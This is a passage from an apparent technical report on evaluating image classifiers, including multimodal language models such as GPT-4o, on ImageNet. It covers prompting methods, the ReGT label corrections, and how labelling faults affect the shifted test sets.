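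Zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on LAIONet was within two points of its accuracy on ImageNet. This may not mean that CLIP is robust to the shift, because the pictures were selected partly with CLIP. LAION's builders had kept only image-text pairs whose CLIP similarity scores were high, and LAIONet's second selection step used CLIP's text encoder. Shirali and Hardt advise caution about this score in the 2025 version of their paper.

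### When the classifier writes its answer

A multimodal language model, such as GPT-4o, takes a picture and a text prompt and writes its answer as text. To score it on ImageNet, an evaluator has to turn that text into one of the 1,000 classes. In 2026, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared three ways of asking:

- **Closed list.** The prompt contains all 1,000 class names, and the model has to pick one.
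- **Free answer.** The prompt contains no list. The evaluator converts the answer to an embedding and takes the class name with the closest embedding.
- **Multiple choice.** The prompt offers four names, one of them correct.

With the closed list, models often give a name that is not on it. Earlier studies counted these answers as errors. Kisel and colleagues instead mapped them to the nearest class name, as for free answers. The accuracies below use ImageNet's original labels and 31,250 validation pictures:

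| Model | Answers outside the list | Closed list, outside answers wrong | Closed list, outside answers mapped | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5% | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9% | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |

LLaVA-OneVision gains more than 18 points when it answers freely, while GPT-4o loses more than four, so a ranking of models by one method may not hold for another. The text encoder that maps free answers to class names also affects scores. In the supplement to *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Qwen3-VL's free answers score from 57.7% to 68.7%, depending on the encoder and on whether the class names are put into prompt templates.

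Multiple choice is much easier, especially if the three wrong names (the distractors) come from random classes. On a sample of 625 pictures, GPT-4o scored:

| Names in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The ImageNet label and three random classes | 99.6% |
| The label and three classes with similar names | 95.9% |
| The label and three classes that a strong ImageNet classifier confuses with it | 90.7% |
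| All 1,000 classes | 74.7% |

A model can thus score near 100% with random distractors and still misclassify a quarter of the pictures when given the full list. A short candidate list has the same effect for CLIP, but the effect is stronger here because the evaluator chooses a new list around the right answer for each picture.

The order of the pictures can also affect the score. When the team sent GPT-4o ten pictures at a time, its accuracy was 75.8% with random batches and 86.0% when all ten came from one class, because the model tended to repeat its answer. An evaluator who reads ImageNet's files class by class could inflate the score this way by accident. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores do not show what the best current models can do, but tests of newer models need the same precautions.

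### Correcting the labels

The 2026 paper also introduces ReGT, a new set of labels for 625 of ImageNet's classes, with 50 validation images each. Trained annotators marked every ImageNet class they could see in each image. The team left out most wild animals, which non-experts label poorly, but kept the dog breeds.

The annotators found one class in 57.8% of the pictures, several in 37.9% and none in 4.3%. In a further 9.6% of all pictures, they found at least one class but not the one in the original label. If $L_i$ is the set of accepted labels for picture $i$, accuracy becomes

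$$\mathrm{acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i \in L_i \ \text{ or } \ L_i = \varnothing\big]$$

Pictures without a valid label count as correct whatever the model answers. The team also treats 12 pairs of classes as interchangeable, including laptop and notebook, sunglass and sunglasses, and bathtub and tub. It applies this rule to the original labels too, so the pairs do not explain the changes below:

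| Model | Original labels | ReGT | Change (points) | Pictures whose only correct label differs from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 82.4% | +6.0 | 38.3% |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 84.1% | 87.1% | +3.0 | 33.9% |
| EfficientNet-L2, trained on ImageNet | 88.2% | 88.9% | +0.7 | 27.2% |
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet | 90.1% | 90.0% | -0.1 | 26.8% |

The gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 shrinks from 13.7 to 7.7 points. This may be because classifiers trained on ImageNet find the right class less often than the others on pictures whose original label was wrong (last column). They presumably learned the same labeling errors from the training pictures.

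An expert relabelled the weasel, mink, polecat and black-footed ferret pictures, and found that only one of the 50 validation pictures labelled "black-footed ferret" shows that species. The team then renamed the class "domestic ferret", after the animal in most of its pictures. On 159 pictures from the four classes, EVA-02 scores higher than the largest SigLIP 2 model with the original labels (73.6% to 67.9%) but lower with the expert's labels (80.5% to 91.8%).

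ReGT also has errors. Its annotators saw the 20 classes that other models ranked most likely, which helped them remember the class list but may have influenced their choices. The team later showed annotators the disputed pictures again, with suggestions from GPT-4o, SigLIP 2 and both sets of labels, without identifying the source of each suggestion. The annotators accepted GPT-4o's answer in about half of the cases, either alone or alongside a ReGT label.

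### Which shifted sets inherit the faults

ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch keep all 1,000 classes, including every ambiguous name. Their pictures may also have some of the same labelling faults, because both teams searched for pictures by class name. A search for "sketch of crane" can return birds and machines for either class, and only the manual check afterwards separates them.

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R avoid most of these problems because their builders chose 200 classes for each that people would not easily confuse. Neither list contains both names from any of the 12 interchangeable pairs. ImageNet-R has "missile", "bathtub" and "husky" without their partners, and ImageNet-A has "breastplate" but not "cuirass". Both lists also leave out the two cranes, the two maillots, "tusker" and "tiger cat".

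The 12 pairs on the full list make up 24 of the 1,000 classes. If two classes have equally many pictures and nothing distinguishes them, every classifier averages 50% on the pair, so the 12 pairs can lower overall accuracy by at most about 1.2 points this way. That is small compared with the drop on ImageNet-Sketch, but larger than many of the differences between methods in papers that rank them by a four-set mean.

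ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R avoid the faults only if the evaluator also restricts the candidate list. Ge and colleagues define theirs as all 1,000 classes, and their scores suggest that they used it for every set. The table compares them with Huang and colleagues' results for zero-shot CLIP with the same encoder:

| Test set | Ge and colleagues, 80 templates | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 62.0% | 60.9% |
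| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.5% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 60.2% | 74.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 30.6% | 47.9% |

The two papers roughly agree on the sets with 1,000 classes but differ by 14 and 17 points on the sets with 200 classes. Using the full list of classes restores every other wrong answer as well as the confusing names, so confusing names account for only part of these differences.

Bad names can also make CLIP look more robust than it is. They lower its accuracy on the full set of ImageNet classes but have little effect on ImageNet-R's 200 classes. If an evaluator uses accuracy on the full set as the reference, the baseline predicts too low a score on ImageNet-R, and part of CLIP's effective robustness comes from the names. Matching the classes removes most of this bias. OpenCLIP's two-point loss on the 151 problem classes probably overstates the bias, because classifiers trained on ImageNet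 also do badly on those classes. Kisel and colleagues found the groups of problem classes by looking at such a classifier's errors.

Corrected labels can distort the comparison in the opposite direction. ReGT covers only ImageNet's validation images, so GPT-4o's score there rises by six points while its score on ImageNet-V2 stays the same. Correcting only the validation labels would therefore overstate the drop between the two sets by six points for GPT-4o and three points for SigLIP 2, but the drop for EVA-02 would be about right.
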